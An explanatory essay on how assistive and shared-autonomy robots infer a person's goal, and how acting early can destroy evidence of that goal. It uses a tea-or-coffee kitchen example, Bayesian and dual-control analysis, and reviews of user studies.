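# How early robot action destroys evidence of a person's intended goal

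## How a robot infers a goal, and what acting early changes

In assistive robotics, goal inference means estimating what a person wants to achieve from what they do, so that a robot can help without an explicit instruction. The robot observes the person's movements or joystick inputs, compares them with what someone pursuing each possible goal would do, and assigns more probability to the goals that fit. When the robot helps, it changes the situation the person is acting in. If it helps very early, the person may stop before making the movements that would have exposed a wrong guess.

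A kitchen gives a small example. A person comes in for a hot drink, and from earlier mornings the robot assigns probability 0.6 to tea and 0.4 to coffee. The two stand in different cupboards. Left alone, the person reaches for the right cupboard 90% of the time and for the wrong one, out of habit or distraction, the other 10%. Suppose the robot waits and sees a reach towards the tea. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one:

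P(tea | reach towards tea) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

If the person had reached towards the coffee, the probability that they wanted coffee would have been 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. So after one reach in either direction, one goal is clearly the most likely, and on 42 mornings out of 100 that goal is coffee.

If the robot instead brings the tea tin before the person reaches for anything, the person sees it coming and waits. The robot then has no reach to update on, and if coffee drinkers are as likely to wait as tea drinkers, its probability that the person wants tea stays at 0.6. Tea was a reasonable guess, but on 40 of 100 such mornings the person wants coffee, and on 36 of those 40 they would have reached for the coffee and the robot would have changed its guess.

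The *goal* is the outcome the person wants, which the robot does not know. The robot's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each candidate goal. *Evidence* is behaviour by the person that is more likely under one candidate goal than another, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures its strength. For example, a reach with a ratio of 9 to 1 in favour of tea turns prior odds on tea of 1.5 to 1 into 13.5 to 1. A yawn is equally likely under both goals, so it has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The robot *commits* when it takes an action that serves one candidate goal at the expense of the others. Bringing the tea tin is therefore a commitment, but filling the kettle is not, because both drinks need hot water.

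*Early action* means committing to a goal when waiting would have brought more evidence, however confident the robot is. A robot that commits at 0.93 confidence still acts early if the person would have reached again. One that fetches tea at 0.6 confidence for somebody who has sat down and closed their eyes may be guessing, but it is not acting early if the person was going to do nothing more.

### Shared autonomy

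*Helping People Through Space and Time* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 200 papers, describes assistance as an arrangement in which the person chooses the goal and the robot has some freedom in how to pursue it. Early action is a risk wherever the robot uses that freedom before a command or while the person is also moving.

Much of the relevant research concerns *shared autonomy*, in which a person's input and a robot's own actions together move the robot or complete the task. In the standard example, a person with a motor impairment steers a robot arm with a joystick. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) uses the case of a two-axis joystick and an arm with seven degrees of freedom to explain why robots have to infer intent from few and noisy signals. In a feeding experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight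 Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), the person had to switch among three control modes to bring a fork to one of several bites of food on a plate. This is slow and tiring, so help is welcome. Each push of the stick moves the arm and also gives the robot some evidence about which bite the person wants.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a table with a tissue and a cup lying in nearly the same direction. The robot concludes that the person wants the tissue and moves the arm along the shortest path, which could equally well lead to the cup, so the person can't tell whether to keep steering or let go. In the paper's controller, the robot takes full control once the joystick input falls below a small threshold, so that a satisfied user can let it finish the task. A user who lets go because the arm seems to be heading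 for the cup produces the same zero input. The robot therefore stops receiving evidence of the person's goal just as the arm begins to move on its own.

### The noisily rational person

Bayes' rule needs to know how likely each action is under each goal. The kitchen example simply stipulated 90%. Working systems usually derive such numbers from a model that Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, call "noisily rational", also known as the Boltzmann model: people tend to choose the better action for their goal, with errors, and the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. In one common form,

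P(u | x, g) = exp(β Q(x, u, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′, g))

Here x is the visible situation, u is the person's action, g is the goal, and Q is the value of that action to somebody with that goal. The sum runs over every action u′ open to the person. The number β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best action. With two cupboards, the probabilities depend only on β times the difference in value between the two reaches. If the person has a 90% chance of reaching for the right cupboard, that product is ln 9, or about 2.2. Doubling β would raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, making the reach correct almost 99% of the time.

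The designer still has to supply Q. Liu and colleagues score an action by how much closer it gets to the goal, minus a penalty for effort. Javdani and colleagues use costs instead, with probability falling exponentially as cost rises. They wrote the cost by hand, making it constant far from the object and proportional to distance close to it, because their users moved fast at first and then slowed down to align the hand.

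In any of these formulas, the value of an action depends on the situation, which the robot changes. Once the tea tin is on the counter, a tea drinker gains nothing by opening the tea cupboard and is much less likely to reach for it. The 90% figure applied to a person acting without help. Hu and Fisac allow for the robot's effect by including its action in Q, so that the person's choice depends on what the robot does. Javdani and colleagues assume instead that users act for their goal without considering the robot's assistance. They state this simplification openly, and it makes inference much easier. How far real people depart from it has to be measured by experiment. A *response model* is the robot's model of how the person behaves, for each goal, after each robot action. If it leaves out the effect of help, the robot will keep predicting reaches that have become pointless.

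### The decision problem in outline

Researchers usually model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential choice in which part of the state is hidden. Javdani and colleagues define the state as a pair (x, g), where x is visible and contains the positions of hands, arm and objects, and g is the person's hidden goal. The robot observes the person's action u and chooses its own action a. Javdani and colleagues assume that the goal is fixed, but people do change their minds, and *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) presents an algorithm that can interpret unexpected behaviour as a change of goal.

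In each round, the person gives an input u, and the robot updates its belief b(g) by multiplying it by P(u | x, g) for each goal and rescaling. The robot then chooses an action a. The situation changes to x′ with probability T(x′ | x, u, a), and the person acts again from there. A policy is a rule that assigns a robot action to each combination of belief, visible situation and user input. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost over the task, including delay and unwanted drinks.

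For each goal, the probability of the person's next action is

P(next action u′ | g, a) = Σ T(x′ | x, u, a) × P(u′ | x′, a, g)

with the sum running over the situations x′ that might result. The robot's action a appears twice on the right-hand side. It helps to determine the situation that the person will face, and it may also change what the person does there. Even on the assumption that the person pays no attention to the robot as such, the first of these channels remains open.

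So the robot's action affects both the world and what the robot will later observe. Some choices of a make the likelihoods under tea and coffee more different. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) builds on the fact that some states reveal much more about a person's objective than others. Other choices of a make the likelihoods more similar. If they become equal, Bayes' rule leaves the robot's belief unchanged, even when applied perfectly.

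An exact solution of the POMDP takes all of this into account, because the value of each action includes the quality of the decisions that follow it. In *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, Javdani (2017) notes that such solutions balance gathering information against making progress on the task, and that finding them is PSPACE-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. Practical robots therefore use approximations, some of which ignore the value of future observations.

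### The dual effect

The same structure appears in control theory. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced the idea that a controller acting on an imperfectly known system must both steer the system and probe it. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, define a control as having a *dual effect* if it can change the estimation of the state as well as the state itself. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains informally that without a dual effect, control may move the state but cannot change how well the controller knows it.

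For a hidden variable with separate categories, such as tea or coffee, Hu and Fisac state the condition in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The belief of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the robot waits for one reach, the expected entropy falls by roughly half, to about 0.46 bits. If it brings the tin and people stand still whichever drink they wanted, the entropy stays at 0.97 bits.

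*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies one of the simplest models that show the effect. A controller chooses an input u and observes y = θu + e, where θ is an unknown number and e is random noise with variance one. If the uncertainty about θ has variance P before the observation, it has variance P / (1 + Pu²) afterwards. Starting from P = 1, an input of 3 cuts the variance to 0.1, while an input of zero leaves it at 1 because the observation is then only noise.

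Many controllers ignore this and follow *certainty equivalence*, which means they act as if their current best estimate were correct. A robot does the same when it brings tea because tea is the most likely goal. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated this approach and four others in a two-step problem with an unknown gain, the number that determines how strongly the input moves the system. In one of their seven cases, the best initial estimate of the gain was zero. Certainty equivalence and three other methods then chose a first input of zero, which revealed nothing about the gain, and their average loss was 24.1 (lower is better). The best first input, found by repeated simulation, reduced the loss to 17.6. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own method, which anticipates future observations, had a loss of 18.7. In the other six cases, the first input happened to reveal something about the gain, and one of the simpler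 methods slightly outperformed theirs.

Those results suggest that a designer can often neglect the dual effect while information keeps arriving on its own, and that the danger is a default action that stops it from arriving. Bar-Shalom and Tse also distinguish a controller that uses each measurement as it comes from one that plans for future measurements. A shared-autonomy system that updates its belief fifty times a second may still be entirely the first kind, making good use of every input without considering whether another will follow.

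In the control examples, a controller learns nothing from an input of zero, so it has to act to learn. In the kitchen, however, the person provides evidence without being asked, so the robot learns a good deal by waiting but may learn nothing if it helps.

Wang and colleagues show that acting on the best estimate (certainty equivalence) can remain optimal even when the input changes the later uncertainty (a dual effect), provided that the expected future cost does not depend on the input. For example, if the kitchen has run out of coffee, the robot loses no useful evidence by failing to see the person reach towards the coffee cupboard.

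### Wrong, slow and missing evidence

A robot can also fail at goal inference in other ways, which have different remedies. Suppose a coffee drinker absent-mindedly reaches for the tea, and the robot's belief that the person wants tea rises to 0.93. This prediction is wrong because the evidence was misleading. If the robot waits, and each reach is an independent draw, a second reach, this time towards the coffee, returns the belief to 0.6, and a third, also towards the coffee, lowers it to 0.14. Better sensing or a better model of the person would reduce such errors, and waiting for more evidence corrects many of them.

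Javdani and colleagues criticized *predict-then-act* systems for slow prediction, since these systems give no help until one goal passes a confidence threshold. In their feeding experiment, such a system took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach its threshold, and it assisted only 31% of the time. The joystick movements gave some evidence of the person's goal, but the bites of food lay close together and the same movements suited several of them. Designers have good reason to want earlier help, and lowering the threshold is the obvious way to get it. But a lower threshold makes the robot commit more often before the person has finished showing which goal they intend.

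A robot can destroy evidence of a person's goal even when its prediction is well calibrated and fast. Suppose it instantly computes a 0.6 probability that a person wants tea, and 60% of such people do want tea. If the robot then fetches the tea, it prevents the reach that would have shown whether this person wanted tea or coffee. A sharper camera would not help, because the reach never happened. More data from the same robot may not help either, since its habit of fetching tea prevents the same reach every morning. If a coffee drinker accepts the tea and drinks it, the record looks like a success. Newman and colleagues raise a related worry that robots that act ahead of commands may influence what users do later in unforeseen ways, which makes it unclear who is setting the goal.

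Recognising the fault requires comparing what happened with what the person would have done if the robot had held back. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) scores assistance with a similar comparison, between what happens with the robot and what would have happened without it. Patel and Chernova found that earlier methods that had looked strong against static models of people did far worse once the simulated person adapted to the robot, and that some created more work than they saved. A language model played the person in those tests, so the size of the drop may not carry over to human users. The objection to static models still holds, because if a simulated person reaches for the coffee whatever the robot does, the test can't show when the robot's help would stop someone from reaching.

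Early action can also produce evidence. A coffee drinker who sees the tea tin and says "coffee, please" has given a *correction*, input that opposes or redirects the help, and a spoken correction probably gives the robot more information than a reach would have. Newman and colleagues count such immediate feedback among the advantages of robots that act at the same time as the user. The benefit depends largely on how likely the particular person is to object. Speaking up takes little effort in a kitchen, but a user who has just spent half a minute nudging a robot arm with a joystick may find it easier to accept the wrong bite of food.

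## Predicting how the person will respond once the robot moves

When the robot sets the tea tin on the counter, a person who wanted tea will mostly just wait. A person who wanted coffee may also stand still and let the robot carry on. They may drink the tea while still preferring coffee, or decide that tea would be nice after all. They may hesitate for a few seconds, looking from the tin to the coffee cupboard. Or they may correct the robot by saying "coffee, please" or walking past it to the coffee cupboard.

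How much the robot can learn from each reaction depends on its response model. Suppose every tea drinker waits silently when the tin arrives, and a share s of coffee drinkers object. Silence then favours tea by a ratio of 1 to 1 − s. If one coffee drinker in ten objects, the ratio is about 1.1 to 1, and silence is almost no evidence for tea. If nine in ten object, the ratio is 10 to 1, which makes silence slightly stronger evidence than a reach towards the tea cupboard, which has a ratio of 9 to 1.

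The value of s also determines how often a mistake is discovered. The person wants coffee on 40 mornings in 100. A robot that waits sees them reach towards the coffee on 36 of those 40 mornings. A robot that fetches the tea first hears an objection on 36 of them if s is 0.9, but on only 4 if s is 0.1. None of the experiments below measured s, but they show which reactions occur and under what conditions.

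### Silence while the robot works

Javdani and colleagues saw people stop giving input in a grasping experiment that preceded their feeding experiment. Ten participants, all with experience in robotics but none with this system, steered a robot arm to a canteen, a block or a cup. The right joystick moved the hand horizontally, the left one raised and lowered it, and a button closed the fingers. Each person picked up each object once with each of two control methods.

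One method, *blend*, was a predict-then-act system. It computed its confidence as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance between the hand and the nearest target, so it gave no help until the hand came within D of a target. The other method, *policy*, helped from the start. It moved the hand towards all three objects at once, weighting each by its probability of being the goal.

People finished sooner with the policy method (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021). The paper plots individual trials but gives no average times, so the average saving in seconds isn't reported. Participants nevertheless felt more in control with blend (p = 0.007). On a scale from 1 for blend to 7 for policy, their mean preference was 2.9, which did not differ significantly from the neutral 4. One participant disliked feeling that the policy method had "a mind of its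 own".

Less joystick input saves the user effort but gives the robot fewer observations, and whether that matters depends on which inputs are missing. Javdani and colleagues plotted the inputs of one participant who preferred the policy method. The participant let the robot do most of the work and added only enough input to correct it for their own goal. In all three policy trials, the participant never pushed the stick along the X axis, because the robot was already moving along it towards every object.

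That silence did not hinder the robot. If all three objects lie ahead of the hand, a person would push forward whether they wanted the cup, the block or the canteen. A forward push is equally likely under each goal, so it would not have changed the robot's belief. The robot's own motion along X did not depend on the belief either. If the best forward speed is v for every goal, the average weighted by the robot's belief is Σ b(g) × v = v, whatever the values of b(g).

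Sideways motion is different. Suppose the cup is to the left, the block straight ahead and the canteen to the right, so that the best sideways speeds are −1, 0 and +1. If the three are equally probable, these speeds average to zero and the robot moves straight ahead without committing to an object. A user who wants the cup then has to push left, which is evidence of that goal. But if the robot already gives the canteen the highest probability, it drifts right on its own. If the user gives no sideways input, the drift continues, because in this system an absence of input leaves the probabilities unchanged.

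A designer can therefore check, for each direction of control, whether the remaining goals require different motions along it. The answer holds only for the goals on the robot's list. If the participant had wanted a fourth object, closer than the other three, the missing input along X would have mattered.

The same behaviour appeared less clearly in the feeding experiment. Under the policy method, many participants gave little input while the robot turned the fork downwards and brought it near all the bites, and then used the joystick to pick one out. Eight of the 22 participants never switched control modes in any policy trial. In these cases the robot still received evidence of the intended bite, though late, because it had not yet chosen one when it finished the movements that were useful for all of them.

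### Input that changes its meaning

People who keep using the joystick may use it differently once the robot helps. Participants in the grasping study who preferred blend often pushed against the policy method, but this doesn't necessarily mean the robot had guessed the wrong object. For one such user, Javdani and colleagues computed what the robot would have done had it known the true goal, and the user's inputs sometimes opposed that motion too. So this user was objecting to how the arm approached the object, and probably not to the choice of object. The user still finished faster with the policy method than with blend.

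In the feeding experiment, some users tried to move the fork slightly because the camera had misjudged the bite's position. The policy method kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot because its only candidate goals were the positions the camera had reported. A correction can raise a goal's probability only if that goal is among the candidates. Otherwise the robot treats the correction as noise, and the user has to work against the arm's motion.

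Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested directly whether people change their inputs when assistance is present. Most shared-control systems rely on a stationarity assumption: users provide input in the same way with assistance as without it. In the first of two studies, 24 participants used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles drifting across a screen. The ball moved so fast that it was hard to control unaided. The velocity applied to it was

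γu + (1 − γ)a

where u is the player's command and a is the command of an assistant that infers which bubble the player is after. Each participant played for 60 seconds at each of three settings: γ = 1 (direct control), γ = 0.5 (assistance) and γ = 0 (guided autonomy). At γ = 0 the keys did not move the ball at all. They only changed the assistant's belief about the goal.

Players popped more bubbles when they had more assistance, and they held down the keys for a smaller share of the time under guided autonomy than at either of the other settings. They reported using specific strategies under direct control, such as moving along diagonals or hunting for bubbles near the edges, but with assistance many said they steered towards a cluster of bubbles and left the details to the assistant.

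Steering towards a cluster is sensible, but it gives little evidence of which bubble in the cluster is the goal. An assistant that assumes stationarity will treat the input as a slightly careless attempt at one bubble. Players also gave the least input under guided autonomy, where input served only as evidence of their goal. This did no visible harm in the game because every bubble was worth ten points, so a wrong guess made almost no difference, whereas bites of food are not interchangeable.

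In their second study, Aronson and Short set up a robot in a public space and had passers-by use it to pick up a cup while the "assistance" drove it away from the true goal. People compensated and reached the cup, so even newcomers can learn to correct a robot that is plainly getting in the way. The study is weaker evidence about how people respond to a robot that offers something almost right, because a person can settle for tea but not for failing to pick up the cup.

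### Hesitation and the candy study

A person may also respond to the robot by reconsidering their choice. Newman, Biswas and colleagues looked for this in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (2020), using three bins of unfamiliar candy. Participants had five seconds to look at the bins before buttons lit up, then pressed one to have a robot arm hand them a bin. They could keep a piece of the candy they chose, which gave them a reason to follow their own taste.

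An eye tracker recorded where each person looked. The robot predicted their choice from a moving average of the time they spent looking at each bin that gave recent glances more weight. After a practice trial and a control trial without early motion, each participant had one experimental trial. In one group the arm moved towards the bin that the predictor ranked first, in another it moved towards the bin ranked last, and in the third it stayed still. The buttons lit up only after the arm had finished moving.

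In the control trial, the predictor picked the right bin for 44% of people, against 33% by chance (p = 0.025). It was better at identifying a bin the person did not want, since the eventual choice was among its top two guesses 80% of the time, against 66% by chance. Participants seem to have ruled out one bin after about three seconds and then looked back and forth between the other two.

After the arm moved towards the bin ranked last, accuracy in predicting the person's first choice fell sharply and recovered only near the end of the trial. In the group without motion, accuracy rose as the decision approached. Newman and colleagues interpret the drop as people restarting their decision. Some participants described something similar. One felt that the robot "wanted" the middle bin and switched from their original choice. Another briefly considered switching but kept their original choice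 to make the robot's job easier.

These comments show that the same motion can lead people to respond in opposite ways. A response model therefore needs to treat hesitation as a separate outcome from acceptance and correction. While a hesitating person reconsiders, their gaze is weak evidence of what they will choose, and a robot that keeps updating on every glance may assign a high probability to an option they are about to reject.

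The quantitative evidence is weaker. When the arm moved towards the suggested bin, 14 of 33 people chose it, while about 11 of 33 in the still group chose their own predicted favourite. The difference was not significant. By a standard power calculation, groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the share rises from one third to about two thirds, so the study could easily have missed a moderate influence on choice. The result for the arm moving towards the last-ranked bin was also not significant.

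The predictor's 44% accuracy also limits the study, because an arm that moved "towards the person's choice" was often heading for something else. Newman and colleagues later trained a better predictor on the data and re-sorted the 66 trials with motion. Thirty of them changed category, although the statistical conclusions stayed the same. In the experimental trial of the group that saw no motion, the original predictor's accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance. Some of these participants wrote that they had chosen bins by position, to see whether the arm could reach all three. So by the third trial, people were responding to the robot even when it stayed still, which makes comparisons with that group harder to interpret. The drop in accuracy appears as a curve for the whole group, without a significance test. A stationary arm beside a bin may also attract glances unrelated to preference.

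Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives 118 people recruited and 21 excluded, which leaves 97, but it analyses 99. It reports a chi-squared value of 0.242 with p = 0.028 for the finding that people followed the arm more often when it moved towards their predicted favourite than when it moved towards the bin ranked last. With one degree of freedom, a value of 0.242 corresponds to p = 0.62, and p would be even higher with more degrees of freedom. At least one of the two numbers is wrong, so the result should be checked against the original counts before anyone relies on it. For the two non-significant tests, the paper reports 1.47 with p = 0.612 and 0.663 with p = 0.751. Those pairs do not match either, but chi-squared values that small are non-significant with any number of degrees of freedom.

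People pressed a button on average 3.9 seconds after the buttons lit up, and the better predictor reached 90% accuracy about a second and a half before the press. The robot's arm had moved a few seconds before that point, when even this predictor was right only about half the time.

### Accepting the robot's choice

When a person who wanted coffee drinks the tea the robot offered, an observer cannot tell whether they accepted something they did not want or came to want tea. If they came to want tea, the robot has met their present goal, but it may also have caused that goal.

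Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment included a fully autonomous method in which the robot chose the bite. With the other three methods, users said beforehand which bite they wanted, but not with this one. One user found it the fastest and easiest method but complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". The user had no joystick control with which to object, so only the comment afterwards showed that the robot had served the wrong bite.

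There is a little evidence that robots can also change people's intentions. Durdu and colleagues (2016) had a robot move around a room in which a person was acting independently, and inferred the person's intention from their location and posture. According to Newman and colleagues' summary, the robot changed the intentions of 68% of 15 participants, and its influence weakened as people became familiar with it. Since 68% of 15 is 10.2, the percentage can't be a simple count of people. It may refer to trials, or the summary may be slightly wrong. The sample is also small. If a robot's influence does weaken with familiarity, a response model fitted to data from someone's first hour with it may overestimate how much they will follow it a month later.

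Some researchers have deliberately included the robot's influence on the person in their models. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that tries to guide its user towards an effective strategy, sometimes against the user's own preference, while keeping the user's trust. They use a bounded-memory model, in which the person's behaviour depends only on the recent history of the interaction. Each user has an *adaptability*, the tendency to switch to the robot's goal when it differs from their own. Adaptability is unknown at the start, so the robot treats it as a hidden part of the state, alongside the goal, and learns it by observing whether the user switches.

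In the kitchen example, suppose that 30% of the people who want coffee switch to tea when the tin appears and the rest insist on coffee. On 100 mornings, 60 people wanted tea from the start and 12 more end up wanting it. A robot that learned only from what people drank would record 72 tea mornings and start the following month with a belief of 0.72 that a person wants tea, instead of 0.6. All 72 people were content with the tea and the record contains no errors, but it no longer measures what people want when the robot leaves them alone.

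In an experiment with human participants, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that their method improved team performance compared with a robot that strictly followed each participant's preference, while trust remained high. Steering people was justified there because one strategy was more effective at the task. That is usually not the case when a robot fetches drinks, but its designer can still use the idea of adaptability to predict when people will give way, without trying to make them do so.

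The approach also requires a lot of computation. Javdani and colleagues call it more general than their own method but intractable for continuous states and actions, such as the positions and velocities of an arm.

### Goals that change for other reasons

People also change their minds on their own, and a robot that has gathered a lot of evidence for the first goal is slow to detect the change. Aronson and Short (2024) explain in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* that evidence for a goal accumulates over time, so after a change of mind, the contrary input has to match all the person's earlier input toward the first goal before the robot's belief changes.

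For example, suppose a person is steering an arm towards either the tea or the coffee, and each push of the joystick carries the same 9 to 1 ratio as a reach in the kitchen. The odds start at 1.5 to 1 in favour of tea. Three pushes towards the tea raise them to about 1,094 to 1. The person then decides on coffee. Three pushes towards the coffee only bring the odds back to 1.5 to 1, and a fourth lowers the probability of tea to 0.14. Until that fourth push, the robot still assigns tea the higher probability and may be pulling the arm towards it.

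Aronson and Short propose a forgetting term, which gives older evidence less weight. If the robot halves the accumulated evidence at each step, the first push towards the coffee lowers the probability of tea to 0.53 and the second lowers it to 0.13. However, forgetting makes the robot overreact to slips. If a person who wants tea accidentally knocks the stick towards the coffee once after the same three pushes, the probability of tea also drops to 0.53, whereas without forgetting it stays at 0.99. If evidence fades with time, even when the person gives no input, the robot's belief gradually returns to its starting value after they let go of the joystick.

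A robot can't notice a change of goal if it has stopped watching the person. In a gift-wrapping experiment by Javdani and colleagues, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two had to avoid working on the same box. The predict-then-act version of the robot chose a box once its prediction reached 50% confidence and did not monitor the person again until it had finished. Its hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's in 8 of 26 trials, while the version that kept updating its prediction never came that close. Some of those near-collisions may have resulted from a wrong first prediction rather than a change of goal, but continued observation would help with both.

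Sometimes the new goal has nothing to do with the task. *Social Cobots* (Görür, Rosman and colleagues, 2018) models a worker who has grown tired, lost motivation or received another assignment, so the worker's new intention may not be among the robot's hypotheses. It also models a worker who is still on the task but does not want the robot's help, for instance out of distrust. The robot first estimates whether the person is available, motivated and capable, and then whether they need help. In the kitchen, somebody who walks out when the robot picks up the tea tin may have remembered a phone call or may resent the interference. A robot whose only hypotheses are tea and coffee has to treat this behaviour as evidence for one of them or ignore it.

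### Estimating how a particular person responds

People respond so differently that a single response model will be wrong for many of them. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) estimate how deeply a person reasons about the robot during the interaction. They use a *level-k* model, in which each player assumes that the other reasons slightly less deeply. At the lowest level, the person acts as if the robot contributed nothing, which is close to what Javdani and colleagues assume about every user. The lowest-level robot responds as well as it can to that person, the next-level person responds to that robot, and so on. The method computes five such models of the person before the interaction starts.

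The robot then compares what happens with what each model predicted. In rounds of 0.06 seconds, it measures the difference ρ between the actual motion of the system and the motion expected under each model, and updates a running total R:

new R = λ × old R + ρ

A model's probability is proportional to exp(−βR), so models that predict badly lose probability. The forgetting factor λ is like the one described above, but the reported benchmark set it to 1, which means no forgetting. The robot infers the effect of the person's input from the motion, so it does not need to measure the input directly.

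In simulation, the estimates moved close to the truth within eight seconds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, fell from between 0.43 and 0.47 to between 0.002 and 0.042 for three kinds of simulated person. Using the full set of probabilities to choose the robot's action lowered the running cost by 40% compared with responding only to the most likely model. This was mainly because the robot did much less, while the simulated person worked slightly harder than under the alternatives.

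Ascencio Trejo and colleagues tested the method under favourable conditions. They drew the simulated people from the same five models that the robot was choosing among, and they state that the method can't identify behaviour outside that set. The robot also knew the goal, which was fixed. In an assistive setting, the robot knows neither the goal nor how the person will respond, and it has to infer both from the same behaviour.

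The difficulty arises even in the kitchen example. Let c be the share of mornings on which the person wants coffee, and let s again be the share of those mornings on which they object to the tea. A robot that always fetches tea hears an objection on a fraction c × s of all mornings. If it hears one on 4 mornings in 100, the person may want coffee on 40 mornings in 100 and rarely object (0.4 × 0.1), or want it on 5 and nearly always object (0.05 × 0.8). Both explanations predict the same record of objections, however long the robot keeps it. To distinguish them, the robot would have to wait on some mornings and watch which cupboard the person opens. That would reveal c, and the record of objections would then give s.

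### What the robot can observe

The table lists the responses by their effect on the evidence. Several have similar signs, so a robot should usually treat a sign as making a response more likely, and use the belief update to infer what that implies about the goal. Where no study has described a sign, the entry is a reasonable guess for a designer to check.

| Response | Effect on evidence of the goal | Visible sign |
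|---|---|---|
| Silent where all remaining goals need the same motion | None lost | Input stops along one axis but continues along others |
| Silent where the goals need different motions | Expected input never arrives; the silence is informative only if people with another goal would have objected | Input falls to zero soon after the robot starts to move |
| Accepts a wrong offer | Hides the goal and looks like a success | Often none at the time; perhaps an unfinished drink or a later complaint |
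| Adopts the robot's goal | Later input supports the robot's guess but says little about the original goal | Input or gaze turns towards the robot's choice just after it moves |
| Changes goal independently | Old evidence points to an abandoned goal and slows the update | Repeated input against a goal that the robot thinks very likely |
| Reconsiders | Weak or contradictory evidence for a while | Gaze moves between options; the choice takes longer |
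| Steers loosely and relies on the robot for detail | Input separates groups of goals but not the goals within a group | Brief, coarse inputs towards a cluster |
| Corrects the robot's choice of goal | Adds strong evidence | Speech, or opposing input that leads towards another candidate |
| Corrects the robot's manner | Adds little about the goal | Opposing input that leads towards no other candidate |
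| Leaves the task or refuses help | Fits none of the candidate goals | Walks away, turns to other work or pushes the robot aside |

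## Updating the belief without counting the robot's own motion as evidence

Once a robot starts to help, it causes part of what it observes. If a shared arm gets closer to the tea, the person may have pushed the joystick that way, or the robot may have moved the arm. A robot that attributes its own motion to the person becomes more confident in its guess without learning anything about what they want.

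### The feedback error

Suppose a person and a robot jointly steer an arm towards one of two tins. The robot's belief in tea is 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The person has let go of the joystick, and the robot moves the arm three steps towards the tea. If the robot infers the goal only from where the arm is, each step looks like the work of somebody who wants tea. Say it misreads every step as 3 to 1 evidence for tea:

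| Robot steps | Odds for tea | Belief in tea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 13.5 to 1 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 40.5 to 1 | 0.98 |

The person gave no input, so the probability that they want coffee is still 40%, but the robot now puts it at about 2%. This error also leaves the robot too confident in tea when later evidence arrives. If the person then pushes the stick towards the coffee, with the usual 9 to 1 likelihood ratio, the robot's belief in tea falls only to 82%. Without the error, the same push would have lowered it from 60% to 14%.

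The error grows faster if the robot helps more when it is more confident. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that assists once its belief in a goal exceeds 0.8. This system does not make the error, but if it did, a single misread step would take a belief of 0.6 past the threshold. The system also caps the belief in any goal at 0.95 to prevent overconfidence. With that cap, the push towards the coffee would lower the belief in tea to 0.68 instead of 0.82, but the robot would still favour the wrong tin.

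Javdani and colleagues trace the error to a computational shortcut. In their version of the noisily rational model, the log-probability of an input u in situation x, for goal g, is

log p(u | x, g) = V(x, g) − C(x, u, g) − V(x⁺, g)

Here V is the expected cost of reaching the goal from a given situation, C is the cost of the current step, and x⁺ is the situation that the input would produce on its own. If the person causes all the motion, each x⁺ is also the next x. When the robot adds up the log-probabilities of successive inputs, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving

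V(start, g) − V(now, g) − total cost of the steps

If each step has the same cost under every goal, the robot can compare goals using only the starting and current positions. This saves computation and is correct for an unaided person. But once the robot adds motion, x⁺ is no longer the next x, and the shortcut counts the robot's progress as the person's. In the example, the 3 to 1 ratio would arise if each robot step lowered the remaining cost for tea by 0.55 and raised it for coffee by 0.55, since e to the power 1.1 is about 3. A similar loop can occur in gaze-based assistance when people look at the arm because it is moving.

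### Using only the person's inputs

Javdani and colleagues avoid the shortcut and multiply the probabilities of the inputs themselves:

p(inputs | states, g) = p(u₁ | x₁, g) × p(u₂ | x₂, g) × … × p(uₜ | xₜ, g)

Each factor is the probability that a person with goal g would give that input from the position the arm had reached, however it got there. Bayes' rule then combines the product of these factors with the prior. In the example, the person gives no input during the three steps, so the belief in tea stays at 0.6. A joystick makes this straightforward because the robot can read the stick separately from the arm's motion.

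Shared-autonomy researchers still use this method. Liu and colleagues update their robot's belief in the same way, and Fu and colleagues describe their update as "functionally identical" to earlier ones. They average the joystick input over one second and compare its direction with the motion the robot would make for each goal. The probability of the input is proportional to exp(β(sim + 1)), where sim is 1 if the directions match and −1 if they are opposite. With β at 1.1, a push straight towards the tea and directly away from the coffee is about nine times as probable if the person wants the tea as if they want the coffee. The robot uses its planned motion to predict what a person with that goal would do, and does not count it as evidence.

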